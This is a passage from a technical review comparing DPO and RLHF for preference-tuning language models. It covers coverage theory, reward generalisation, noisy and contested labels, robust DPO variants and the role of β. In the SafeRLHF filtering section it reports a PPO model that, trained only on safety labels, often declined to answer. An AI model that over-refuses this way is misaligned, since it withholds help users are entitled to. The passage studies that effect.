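Song and colleagues provide the main theoretical account of these results. They use two coverage conditions, each of which caps the ratio of a policy's probabilities to the reference model's at a constant. DPO needs the cap to hold for every policy (global coverage), while RLHF needs it only for policies near the reference model (local, or partial, coverage). Their proof for DPO improves on Xu and colleagues' counter-example because it doesn't require an infinite gap in reward.

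Song and colleagues assume that the true rewards are finite and that, on responses written by the reference model, the average squared difference between DPO's implicit reward and the true reward is at most a small number ε. Even under these assumptions, DPO can produce an arbitrarily bad policy.

Suppose β = 1, the reference model gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and people prefer y₁ to y₂ 80 per cent of the time. The optimal policy is (0.8, 0.2, 0). If the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ each fall by 0.1, their probabilities are multiplied by about 0.905 and the remainder goes to y₃, so the policy becomes (0.724, 0.181, 0.095). The squared error in the implicit rewards is only 0.01 on the responses in the data, and the DPO loss is unchanged because the ratio of y₁ to y₂ is still four to one. But the reference model never produces y₃, so the policy's KL divergence from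 it is infinite and the policy's value is minus infinity.

RLHF can't do this if its reward model gives only scores between −R and R. The RLHF policy must do at least as well on the objective as the reference model, whose KL penalty is zero. Its average reward can exceed the reference model's by at most 2R, so its penalty can't be larger than that:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le 2R$$

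The policy therefore stays within a KL divergence of 2R/β from the reference model, which is why local coverage is enough. DPO's implicit reward has no such limit, because a log-ratio can be as large as the policy makes it. If J is the value of the RLHF objective with the true reward, and both methods have the same error ε on responses from the reference model, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

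The local constant is never larger than the global one, so RLHF's bound is at least as good as DPO's. Song and colleagues prove a similar failure for identity preference optimisation (IPO), which trains on preference pairs with a different loss. The weakness therefore seems to come from applying the penalty only to a fixed set of responses, not from the form of the DPO loss.

For real models, the difference is one of degree. Global coverage always holds for some C, because no response has a probability of exactly zero. But a 100-token response can easily have a probability of 10⁻³⁰, like the refusal in the earlier example. C must then be at least 10³⁰, and ε would have to be below about 10⁻⁶⁰ for the guarantee to be useful.

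RLHF's protection also has limits. Suppose the reference model gives y₃ a probability of 10⁻³⁰ instead of zero. With β = 1, RLHF's exact solution would match the bad policy above only if the reward model scored y₃ at about 67. With β = 0.1 and the other rewards scaled down to match, a score of 6.7 would be enough. Xu and colleagues used β = 0.1 and clipped their reward scores at 20, so their limit would have allowed that score. PPO would probably avoid y₃ anyway, because it can reinforce only what it samples, and it would practically never sample a response that rare unless training on similar ones had first made it more likely. The theorem doesn't cover this protection, which comes from the way PPO searches.

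Omitting responses from the preference data isn't always harmful. In a separate analysis, Song and colleagues use a linear model, in which responses share features. If the data cover those features well, DPO can correctly raise the probability of the best response even though it never appears in a pair, and lower the probabilities of the two responses that do appear. Without shared features, DPO can just as easily raise the probability of a poor response.

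If the missing KL penalty is the problem, adding it to DPO should help. Song and colleagues' method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the fixed preference pairs. It also samples responses from the current policy and penalises their divergence from the reference model, which requires no labels or reward model. The table shows results on Reddit summaries with two sizes of the Pythia language model, averaged over three runs, with GPT-4 as the judge.

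| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The KL figures also show how far DPO can drift from its data. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a divergence of 69 means at least 1.3 per token. On average, the larger DPO model gave the tokens it chose nearly four times the probability that the reference model gave them. These factors multiply over a whole summary, so the model wrote text that the reference model would almost never produce.

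HyPO's results support the theory, since it used the same preference labels as DPO and added only a penalty on fresh samples. But a larger β would also have kept DPO closer to the reference model, so the comparison would be stronger if both methods had the same KL divergence. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO in comparable published results. The penalty prevents needless drift from the reference model, but it provides no information about which new responses are good.

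Song and colleagues got mixed results on general chat when they trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a strong baseline, DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 26.0 to 28.4 per cent and HyPO raised it to 30.7. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of ten, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

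### Does the implicit reward carry over to new responses?

In theory, both methods have the same error on familiar responses, but the theory does not predict how well each kind of reward generalises to unfamiliar ones. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, measured this by training ordinary (explicit) reward models and DPO policies on the same pairs, then counting how often each gave the higher reward to the preferred response in new pairs. A DPO policy ranks a pair wrongly when training has raised the probability of the rejected response relative to the preferred one, compared with the reference model.

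The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. Each was trained on one of three datasets and tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models; guessing would score 50.

| Training data | Implicit, same dataset | Explicit, same dataset | Implicit, other datasets | Explicit, other datasets |
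|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

The explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward were both just under 77 per cent accurate on familiar data. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate for all nine combinations of model and training data, by 1.0 to 4.9 points and 2.8 on average. But its accuracy still fell by about 10 points on unfamiliar data, compared with 13 for the implicit reward. Most of the loss is therefore common to both methods, and an RLHF policy that moves far from the preference data will also be optimising a much less reliable reward.

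These datasets differ in their prompts, responses and labellers, so Lin and colleagues ran two more tests with Gemma 2B to separate the effect of prompts from that of responses. In one, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with labels from the same group of people. In the other, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but replaced the test responses with new ones from two versions of Llama 3 8B, which GPT-4 then labelled. The implicit reward did worse in both. The second test is closer to what happens during training, when the policy begins to write text that its dataset doesn't contain.

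There were exceptions after training on Chatbot Arena. Gemma 2B was about 1 point more accurate with the implicit reward when tested on UltraFeedback or Nectar. The implicit reward also scored higher on RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, by 60.1 to 56.3, but it scored 5 to 7 points lower there after training on either of the other datasets.

A few points of reward accuracy can matter when the reward is used to label further training data. Lin and colleagues first trained Gemma 2B with DPO, which raised its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9 to 10.1 per cent. They then ran two rounds of iterative DPO, in which the policy generated eight responses to each new prompt and the responses with the highest and lowest rewards became a preference pair. The win rate rose to 13.9 per cent with labels from the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1 per cent with labels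 from DPO's own implicit reward. The loss and prompts were the same, so the difference came from the reward, although they tested only one small model.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that implicit rewards generalise differently from explicit ones trained on the same pairs because they rely more on superficial cues in the tokens. An explicit reward model applies one extra layer to the network's internal representation of the response, whereas DPO's implicit reward adds up the changes in log-probability of the response's tokens. Suppose the preferred responses in training refuse with "I can't help with that", and a new response refuses with "Sorry, this isn't something I'll do". The two may have similar representations, so a layer that rewards one will probably reward the other. But they share few tokens, so making those of the first refusal more likely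 may do little to raise the second's implicit reward.

The paper reports that implicit rewards often generalise worse, both when the wording changes and on data like their training data. On familiar data, Lin and colleagues found no consistent gap, but Swamy and colleagues found one on Reddit summaries. The evidence for a disadvantage is therefore more consistent on unfamiliar responses than on familiar ones.

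### Unfamiliar prompts

Some recent work tries to prepare DPO for conditions after release. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, consider three changes: a different mix of user groups or topics, different prompts within a group, and different preferences about the same responses. Their method modifies DPO to guard against each:

- It gives more weight to the groups on which the policy currently does worst.
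- It shifts the numerical representation of each prompt slightly, in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains on the result.
- It assumes that a small share of the labels might be reversed, which stops the margin between two responses from growing without limit.

Jian and Yang tested TPO on a benchmark made from short social-media posts. The first four tokens of a post served as the prompt, and each model wrote eight continuations. A scoring model rated them for fear and anger, with most of the weight on fear during training. The table shows the percentage of new pairs that Qwen2.5-0.5B ranked correctly, averaged over three runs.

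| Test condition | DPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 86.9 | 87.0 |
| Different mix of groups | 81.8 | 84.6 |
| Synonym in the prompt | 83.2 | 85.5 |
| Most weight on anger | 82.9 | 85.4 |
| All three changes | 82.6 | 85.3 |

DPO lost 4 to 5 points under each change, and TPO recovered roughly half of that or more. With Llama 3.2 1B, DPO lost less than 2 points under any of the changes, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the model. The changes were also mild. The altered prompts replaced at most one word with a synonym, from a list of six words. Even after the switch from fear to anger, Qwen lost only 4 points, which suggests that the two scoring rules ranked most pairs the same way.

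Larger models showed little general benefit. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.4 on IFEval with DPO and between 77.5 and 79.6 with TPO, depending on the setting. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods' scores differed by no more than half a point.

TPO also leaves the responses in each pair unchanged, so it doesn't address a policy that has drifted from them. Jian and Yang compared TPO only with DPO and its variants, so their results don't show whether RLHF would handle the same prompts better. One practical advantage of RLHF is that it can train on unlabelled prompts from the new setting, as Ivison and colleagues did with school mathematics. But the reward model would then have to judge responses to unfamiliar prompts, and Lin and colleagues found that explicit rewards also lose accuracy on these.

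## How do mislabelled and contested preferences affect DPO?

A preference dataset whose responses closely resemble the model's own can still train it badly, because some labels are poor guides to which response is better. Researchers often call all such labels noise, but they have different causes. An annotator may mark the worse response as preferred by mistake. The two responses may be about equally good, which makes the label nearly random. Or people may judge the pair carefully and disagree because they want different things.

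A dataset with one label per pair can't distinguish mislabelled preferences from contested ones. Suppose everyone prefers response A to response B, but annotators click the wrong button 20 per cent of the time. A then wins 80 per cent of the labels, the same share it would win if nobody made a mistake and 20 per cent of people preferred B. Likewise, an even split can occur because annotators find the two responses equally good or because they strongly disagree about which is better. Anyone who corrects the labels therefore has to assume what caused the split.

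The effect of random mistakes is easy to calculate when data are unlimited. If a share p of people prefer one response, and mistakes flip labels at a rate ε, that response wins with probability

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, q is 0.68, and the best-fitting reward gap falls from 1.386 to 0.754. Flipped labels can't reverse which response is preferred while ε is below one half. For closely matched responses, the gap shrinks by a factor of about 1 − 2ε, or 0.6 here, which changes the best policy as much as raising β from 0.1 to about 0.17 would. This applies to both RLHF and DPO. The more serious danger is that a network trained on limited data will fit individual labelling mistakes.

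*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of noisy pairs in real datasets at 20 to 40 per cent and attributes the noise to lack of knowledge, carelessness and social bias. Its theory assumes that without these causes everyone would agree on the better response, so it counts all genuine disagreement as error.

### Removing pairs from SafeRLHF

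Xu and colleagues also tested how the choice of SafeRLHF pairs affects DPO and PPO. They first removed pairs with two unsafe responses, then also removed pairs with two safe responses, leaving only pairs with one of each.

| Pairs removed | Method | Helpfulness | Harm score (lower is better) | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DPO | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| Both unsafe | DPO | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
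| Both unsafe, and both safe | DPO | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| None | PPO | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| Both unsafe | PPO | 5.88 | −9.12 | 92.6% |
| Both unsafe, and both safe | PPO | −8.04 | −4.51 | 94.9% |

DPO became safer and more helpful when trained without pairs in which both responses were unsafe. Such a pair trains the policy to favour one unsafe answer over another, which may raise the probability of similar unsafe answers. Without these pairs, PPO became more helpful but less safe.

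Removing the pairs of two safe responses made DPO much safer but less helpful, and it reduced PPO's helpfulness far more. The remaining labels all concerned safety, and refusing is always safe. Xu and colleagues report that the PPO model often declined to answer. Because the labels left out helpfulness, PPO's stronger optimisation made the result worse. Across the choices of pairs, the safety rate varied by 24 points for DPO and 7 for PPO, while helpfulness varied by 5.3 for DPO and 13.9 for PPO. Their conclusion that DPO is more sensitive to the choice of pairs is therefore true of safety but not of helpfulness.

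The unfiltered runs also started from different models, PPO from the Alpaca model and DPO from the model with further SFT on safe responses. When started from the latter, unfiltered PPO scored 4.47 on helpfulness. If the filtered PPO runs also started there, removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe added only 1.41 to PPO's helpfulness, not 4.19.

The filters also affect the paper's main comparison on this dataset. The DPO scores in that comparison match the most heavily filtered run, and the PPO scores match the unfiltered run. If only pairs in which both responses were unsafe had been removed, DPO would have been more helpful than PPO (2.46 against 1.69) but much less safe.

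None of this measures the effect of mistakes or disagreement, because the labels on the removed pairs may all have been correct and uncontroversial. The filters changed both the number of labels and what they were about.

### How a flipped label pulls on the policy

In the DPO gradient, each pair has a weight of β times σ(−m), where σ is the sigmoid function and m is the policy's margin in favour of the response labelled as preferred. If the policy has already learned the right order with a margin of 2, a correctly labelled pair has a sigmoid term of 0.12 and barely affects training. If the label is flipped, m becomes −2 and the term rises to 0.88, which gives the pair 7.4 times the weight. In general, this ratio is e to the power of the margin, so a wrong label has more influence the more strongly the policy favours the better response.

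With a 20 per cent flip rate, there are four correct labels for every flipped one. If the pairs are all similar, the labels' pulls balance at a margin of log 4, or about 1.386, where a flipped label pulls four times as hard as a correct one. But a large network can also fit unusual pairs individually, so it may learn to favour the worse response in a flipped pair without losing much accuracy on the others.

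Wang and colleagues point out that RLHF's reward model is trained with the same logistic loss as DPO, so its gradient gives flipped pairs the same weight. Any advantage RLHF has in handling them must come from somewhere else. If reward models tend to learn simpler functions, as Swamy and colleagues suggest, they may be less likely to fit isolated mistakes. A flipped label also affects RLHF's policy only through the reward model, whereas DPO trains the policy directly to favour the worse response. However, reinforcement learning searches for high rewards, some of which may result from the reward model's errors.

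### The same flips in both methods

Wang and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They flipped 20 or 40 per cent of the labels in two datasets, then trained ordinary reward models and DPO policies on them. They used each reward model to select the best of 20 responses from the SFT model, and GPT-5 compared the selected response with the SFT model's default response. GPT-5 also compared each DPO policy's response with the SFT model's. The table shows the win rates, in per cent, with 0, 20 and 40 per cent of labels flipped.

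| Model and task | Reward model, best of 20 | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 80.0 / 78.3 / 69.7 | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4 / 76.4 / 69.1 | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 63.4 / 55.5 / 43.9 | 75.4 / 68.2 / 58.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3 / 76.2 / 63.3 | 73.9 / 65.4 / 54.5 |

Without added flips, the reward models and DPO averaged about the same, at 76.0 and 76.7. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, the reward models lost 14.5 points on average and DPO lost 17.1. DPO lost more in three of the four cases. On Qwen's dialogue task, the reward model lost more, and its choices ended up worse than the SFT model's default responses.

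This small difference probably overstates any advantage of RLHF. Randomly flipped labels shrink reward gaps, so a DPO policy moves less from its starting point, but shrinking every gap doesn't change which of 20 responses scores highest. Choosing the best of 20 is also mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of at most about 2, compared with the 45 and 69 that Song and colleagues measured for DPO on summaries. PPO could move much further and find more of the reward model's errors. Wang and colleagues tested how well the reward models choose among responses. They didn't train a PPO policy on the flipped data, so their results don't show how well RLHF copes with mistaken labels.

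### Correcting the loss

Robust DPO (rDPO), from *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), changes the loss so that its average over flipped and correct labels equals the loss on clean labels. Let ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) be the ordinary loss, and let L be the corrected one. If labels flip at a known rate ε, L must satisfy two equations, one for each possible true label:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m)+\varepsilon\,L(-m)=\ell(m), \qquad (1-\varepsilon)\,L(-m)+\varepsilon\,L(m)=\ell(-m)$$

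Multiplying the left-hand equation by 1 − ε and the other by ε, then subtracting, eliminates L(−m) and gives

$$L(m)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At a flip rate of 20 per cent, L(m) is 1.333ℓ(m) − 0.333ℓ(−m). For the earlier pair with a margin of 0.3, ℓ(0.3) is 0.554 and ℓ(−0.3) is 0.854, so the corrected loss is 0.454 if the label is right and 0.954 if it is flipped. The average, weighted 80 to 20, is 0.554, which equals ℓ(0.3), the uncorrected loss on a clean label.

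Label smoothing, which researchers also call conservative DPO or cDPO, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it:

$$L_{\mathrm{smooth}}(m)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

For a single label, this loss is lowest at a margin of log[(1 − ε)/ε], or 1.386 for ε = 0.2, so no label can push the margin towards infinity. But smoothing doesn't correct the flipped labels, and it has the same effect on the average loss as flipping another 20 per cent of the labels at random.

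In distributionally robust optimisation, training allows for data distributions that differ somewhat from the observed one. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies this to DPO in a method called Dr.DPO. With its temperature set to 1, the loss is the negative log of the average of σ(m) over all pairs. This multiplies each pair's usual gradient by a weight proportional to σ(m), which is small when the policy disagrees with the label.

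Wang and colleagues propose unbiased DPO (UDPO), whose loss is, up to a constant,

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing the label if annotators flip a fraction ε of labels. The gradient shrinks towards zero when the policy strongly contradicts a label, because the loss treats that label as probably wrong.

The next table compares these losses when everyone agrees on the better response, the policy prefers it by a margin of 2, and 20 per cent of labels are wrong. Each pull is towards the response labelled as better, and the values omit the common factor β. A positive net pull increases the policy's margin in favour of the better response.

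| Loss | Pull of a correct label | Pull of a flipped label | Net pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| Label smoothing | −0.08 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| Robust DPO | 0.45 | 1.21 | +0.12 |
| Dr.DPO | 0.14 | 0.14 | +0.09 |
| UDPO | 0.09 | 0.23 | +0.02 |

Only robust DPO matches the clean-label pull of 0.12, but only on average. At this flip rate, an individual label's pull never falls below 0.33, so training keeps increasing the margin in every pair, including the flipped ones, and the loss has no minimum. Dr.DPO avoids this by giving flipped and correct labels equal pull, and it doesn't require the flip rate as an input.

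Robust DPO and UDPO both need an estimate of ε, the share of labels that are flipped, and a wrong estimate can erase real disagreement. If people really prefer a response 80 per cent of the time and a developer assumes that 20 per cent of labels are flipped, both losses push the margin towards infinity, as if the preference were unanimous. Dr.DPO at this temperature does the same to any majority. Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating ε does not harm UDPO, but their proof assumes that people never really disagree.

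Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, are more cautious about close calls. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimated probability q that people prefer a response, for example the share of annotators who chose it. It then trains on the least favourable probability within a range around q:

$$q \pm \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

where ρ sets the width of the range. With q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1, the policy settles at a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.80, which roughly halves the margin. If q lies between about 0.35 and 0.65, the range includes 0.5 and the best margin is zero. With a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, the range disappears, and the method is the same as DPO.

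### Which corrections work in practice?

The papers that ran these noise experiments also propose new methods, so their comparisons between older methods are more trustworthy than their results for the new ones. This table averages Wang and colleagues' win rates over the two models and two tasks. IPO is the preference loss that Song and colleagues also analysed.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
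|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.7 | 69.7 | 59.7 |
| Label smoothing | 73.7 | 68.0 | 59.8 |
| IPO | 81.5 | 79.3 | 69.9 |
| Robust DPO | 84.3 | 79.5 | 75.0 |
| Dr.DPO | 84.5 | 82.6 | 75.8 |
| UDPO (their method) | 86.3 | 85.0 | 76.8 |

Robust DPO's lead over DPO grew from 7.6 points with no added label flips to 15.3 points with 40 per cent of labels flipped, as expected if it corrects for labelling errors. The 7.6-point lead could come from errors already in the data, or the altered loss may train better in this set-up regardless of errors.

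*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) reports a similar test with Llama 2 7B, in which GPT-5.1 compared each method with plain DPO on 800 prompts. With 20 per cent of the preference labels flipped on the summary task, wins exceeded losses by 33 percentage points for robust DPO and 44 for Dr.DPO, while losses exceeded wins by 22 for label smoothing. On dialogue, the figures were +25, +40 and −21. IPO lost to DPO at every flip rate on both tasks, although it beat DPO on average in Wang and colleagues' test, so the ranking of some methods depends on the set-up.

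Their own method, PACMR-DPO, learns a weight for each pair, on the principle that a preference should stay the same when the prompt is translated into Chinese and back. On summaries with 20 per cent of preferences flipped, it gave correct pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. On dialogue with 40 per cent flipped, the weights were 0.52 and 0.50, so it barely separated them. Its net win there was 24 points, almost the same as Dr.DPO's.

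Qu and colleagues also tried σ(m) as a fixed weight, which is the weight Dr.DPO applies at a temperature of 1. On summaries, the fixed weight's results were within about 1 point of Dr.DPO's at every flip rate. Giving less weight to labels that the policy already disagrees with may therefore explain most of Dr.DPO's benefit.

That benefit doesn't appear everywhere. Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback, using preference probabilities estimated by a reward model. They mixed in the opposite preference at a rate of 30 or 60 per cent. The table shows how often the same reward model scored each policy's response above the dataset's preferred one.

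| Method | No noise | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr.DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

DPO and Dr.DPO both scored higher than DPO-PRO at 30 per cent noise, although the text claims that DPO-PRO did best at every noise level. At 60 per cent, the training preferences are mostly wrong, so a method can do better by learning less from them. Unlike random mistakes, the noise shifts every pair's probability by the same rule, and no individual label is unusually wrong. That may be why DPO lost so little at 30 per cent.

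In a second task, designing reward functions for a maternal health programme, DPO-PRO won 35.3 per cent of comparisons without noise and 63.9 per cent with 30 per cent noise. Noise shouldn't improve the results that much, so this test is weak evidence for any of the methods.

Label smoothing has the most consistent record, which is poor. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared it with DPO on three models and seven benchmarks without adding any noise, and label smoothing did worse in 18 of the 21 cases. It also did worse than DPO in every one of Qu and colleagues' tests. The calculation above suggests that this is because smoothing weakens correct labels as well as wrong ones, even though it stops the policy from becoming overconfident.

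### Pairs with little to choose between them

Ties harm training differently from flips. In a tie, either response is equally likely to be labelled as preferred, so the effects cancel out over many ties. Each label still changes the policy, which adds noise to training and may teach the policy to favour incidental features that the "preferred" responses happen to share.

PLC-DPO is meant to handle flips and ties separately. During training, it compares each pair's margin with the recent average. If the margin is unusually high, the method keeps the label; if it is unusually low, the method mostly trains on the reversed label; and if it is close to average, the method discourages a large margin in either direction. Because the policy's own margins determine how each label is used, the method risks reinforcing the policy's errors. After training with 20 per cent of labels flipped, a flipped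 pair received a higher "flip" score than an unflipped one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

To test the effect of ties, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30 per cent of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs of equally scored responses. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points, so ties appear to harm ordinary DPO. On the original data, ties mattered less than flips. Removing the treatment of ties from PLC-DPO lowered its average win rate against DPO from 59.0 to 57.6 per cent, while removing the treatment of flips lowered it to 51.6. The experiment used one small model, with a reward model as the judge, and didn't compare DPO with RLHF.

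### When people want different things

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined datasets with several judgements of each pair of responses and attributed most of the disagreement to vague prompts and different tastes in style, not to mistakes. Correcting the labels that disagree for these reasons would remove information about what people want.

PLC-DPO barely detects this kind of disagreement. On MultiPref, a dataset with several annotators per pair, its average "tie" weight was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous and 0.090 when they disagreed. Even a much better detector would only stop the policy from favouring one response, without showing which users want which response.

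*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2023) shows that fitting a single reward to everyone's pooled labels amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks responses by their average share of wins. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Most people prefer A to B, but B has the higher average because it always beats C, while A beats C only 60 per cent of the time. If all pairs are equally common, the reference model is uniform and β = 1, the best-fitting policy gives B a probability of 51 per cent, A 38 per cent and C 11 per cent.

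B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the result depends on which pairs the developer collected. If the dataset had compared only A with B, the policy would have favoured A. The result also doesn't reflect how strongly people prefer one answer to another. A technical explanation that was slightly better for 60 per cent of readers and useless to the rest would still win 60 per cent of the labels.

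When groups of annotators disagree, DPO and RLHF reach the same compromise between them if their models can express the same rewards. The problem therefore comes from using one reward for everyone and isn't specific to DPO. A developer who knows which group each annotator belongs to can train separate reward models or policies, or include the group in the prompt. If the groups are unknown, neither method can recover them from pooled labels.

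Collecting more labels helps only if the developer knows whether annotators disagree because of mistakes or because of different preferences. Suppose five people label each pair and the dataset records the majority's choice. If everyone agrees on the better response but each annotator makes a mistake 20 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong for only about 6 per cent of pairs. If instead 20 per cent of people prefer the other response, the same procedure reduces their share of the labels from 20 per cent to about 6. Training on the individual votes would keep their share at 20 per cent, but in the first case it would also keep the mistakes.

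## What does β control, and how much does its value matter?

β sets how strongly training penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. Developers choose its value before training, and published experiments have used values from below 0.001 to 0.5. In theory, a higher value keeps the policy closer to the reference model. But β also multiplies the gradient, so a higher value can make the policy move faster at first.

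### The policy that β implies

Let Δ be the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

DPO's predicted probability for the label is σ(βΔ). If a share p of people prefer one response and data are unlimited, the best fit has βΔ = log[p/(1 − p)]. Compared with the reference model, the policy therefore multiplies the odds between the two responses by

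$$e^{\Delta} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For an 80/20 preference, this factor is 4 at β = 1, 16 at β = 0.5 and about a million at β = 0.1. If the reference model finds the two responses equally likely, the policy at β = 0.1 generates the response that a fifth of people prefer about once for every million times it generates the other. RLHF's exact solution for the same reward and β gives the same ratio.

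Small changes to each token can produce a factor of a million. If both responses have 100 tokens, it's enough to make each token of the preferred response about 7 per cent more likely and each token of the rejected one about 7 per cent less likely. The factor depends strongly on how divided people are. At β = 0.1, a 55/45 preference changes the odds by a factor of only 7.4.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that β is the weight on the KL penalty divided by the amount of noise in human judgements. The usual derivation sets the noise to 1. If annotators are twice as noisy and the developer doubles the KL weight, β and the DPO loss stay the same, so the preference pairs alone can't separate the two quantities.

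### When one response always wins

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023), Azar, Rowland and colleagues show that β has no effect on the optimum when the labels are unanimous. If p = 1, the odds p/(1 − p) are infinite, and they remain infinite when raised to the power 1/β. The fitted policy then gives the losing response zero probability, however high β is and however probable that response is under the reference model.

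Unanimous labels are common even when people disagree. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous. Even with three labels per pair, if people prefer one response 80/20, all three labels will match 52 per cent of the time.

RLHF's reward model has the same problem in theory, because its loss also keeps falling as the reward gap grows. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice reward models underfit and stop at a finite gap. If that gap is R, RLHF's optimal policy multiplies the odds by e^(R/β), so β still limits how far the odds shift. DPO doesn't first fit a finite reward and then apply β to it. Its training still stops at a finite Δ, but that value depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on β.

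Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error that gives Δ a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so training raises Δ when it is below 5 and lowers it when it is above. When labels vary, their opposing effects on Δ partly cancel, and the best value of Δ is (2p − 1)/(2β). The table shows how much each method's optimum multiplies the odds at β = 0.1.

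| Share preferring the better response | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 1 million | 20 |
| 95% | 6 trillion | 90 |
| 100% | infinite | 148 |

IPO's factor can't exceed 148 here, so a pair with a single label can't push the policy arbitrarily far. But IPO's optimum depends directly on the share of people who prefer a response, rather than on a Bradley-Terry reward as in DPO, so the same β means different things in the two losses. To match DPO's factor of a million on an 80/20 pair, IPO would need a β of about 0.022.

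Like DPO, IPO still leaves responses outside the dataset unconstrained.

### How β changes the speed of training

The DPO gradient weights each pair by βσ(−βΔ). At the start of training Δ is 0, so the weight is β/2, which is 0.05 at β = 0.1 and 0.005 at β = 0.01. So with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and a fixed learning rate, the first step at β = 0.01 is a tenth as large as at β = 0.1, and a developer who lowers β to let the policy move further also makes it move more slowly.

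Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SGD on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, and found that the initial gradients were proportional to β to within about 2 per cent across a twentyfold range. The final KL divergence was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, but the policy hardly moved at the lowest values of β. If β controlled only the distance from the reference model, the lowest value would have produced the largest divergence.

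Kruzhilov explains this peak with a simple model in which training on a pair effectively stops once the derivative falls below some small tolerance τ. Solving for Δ gives

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

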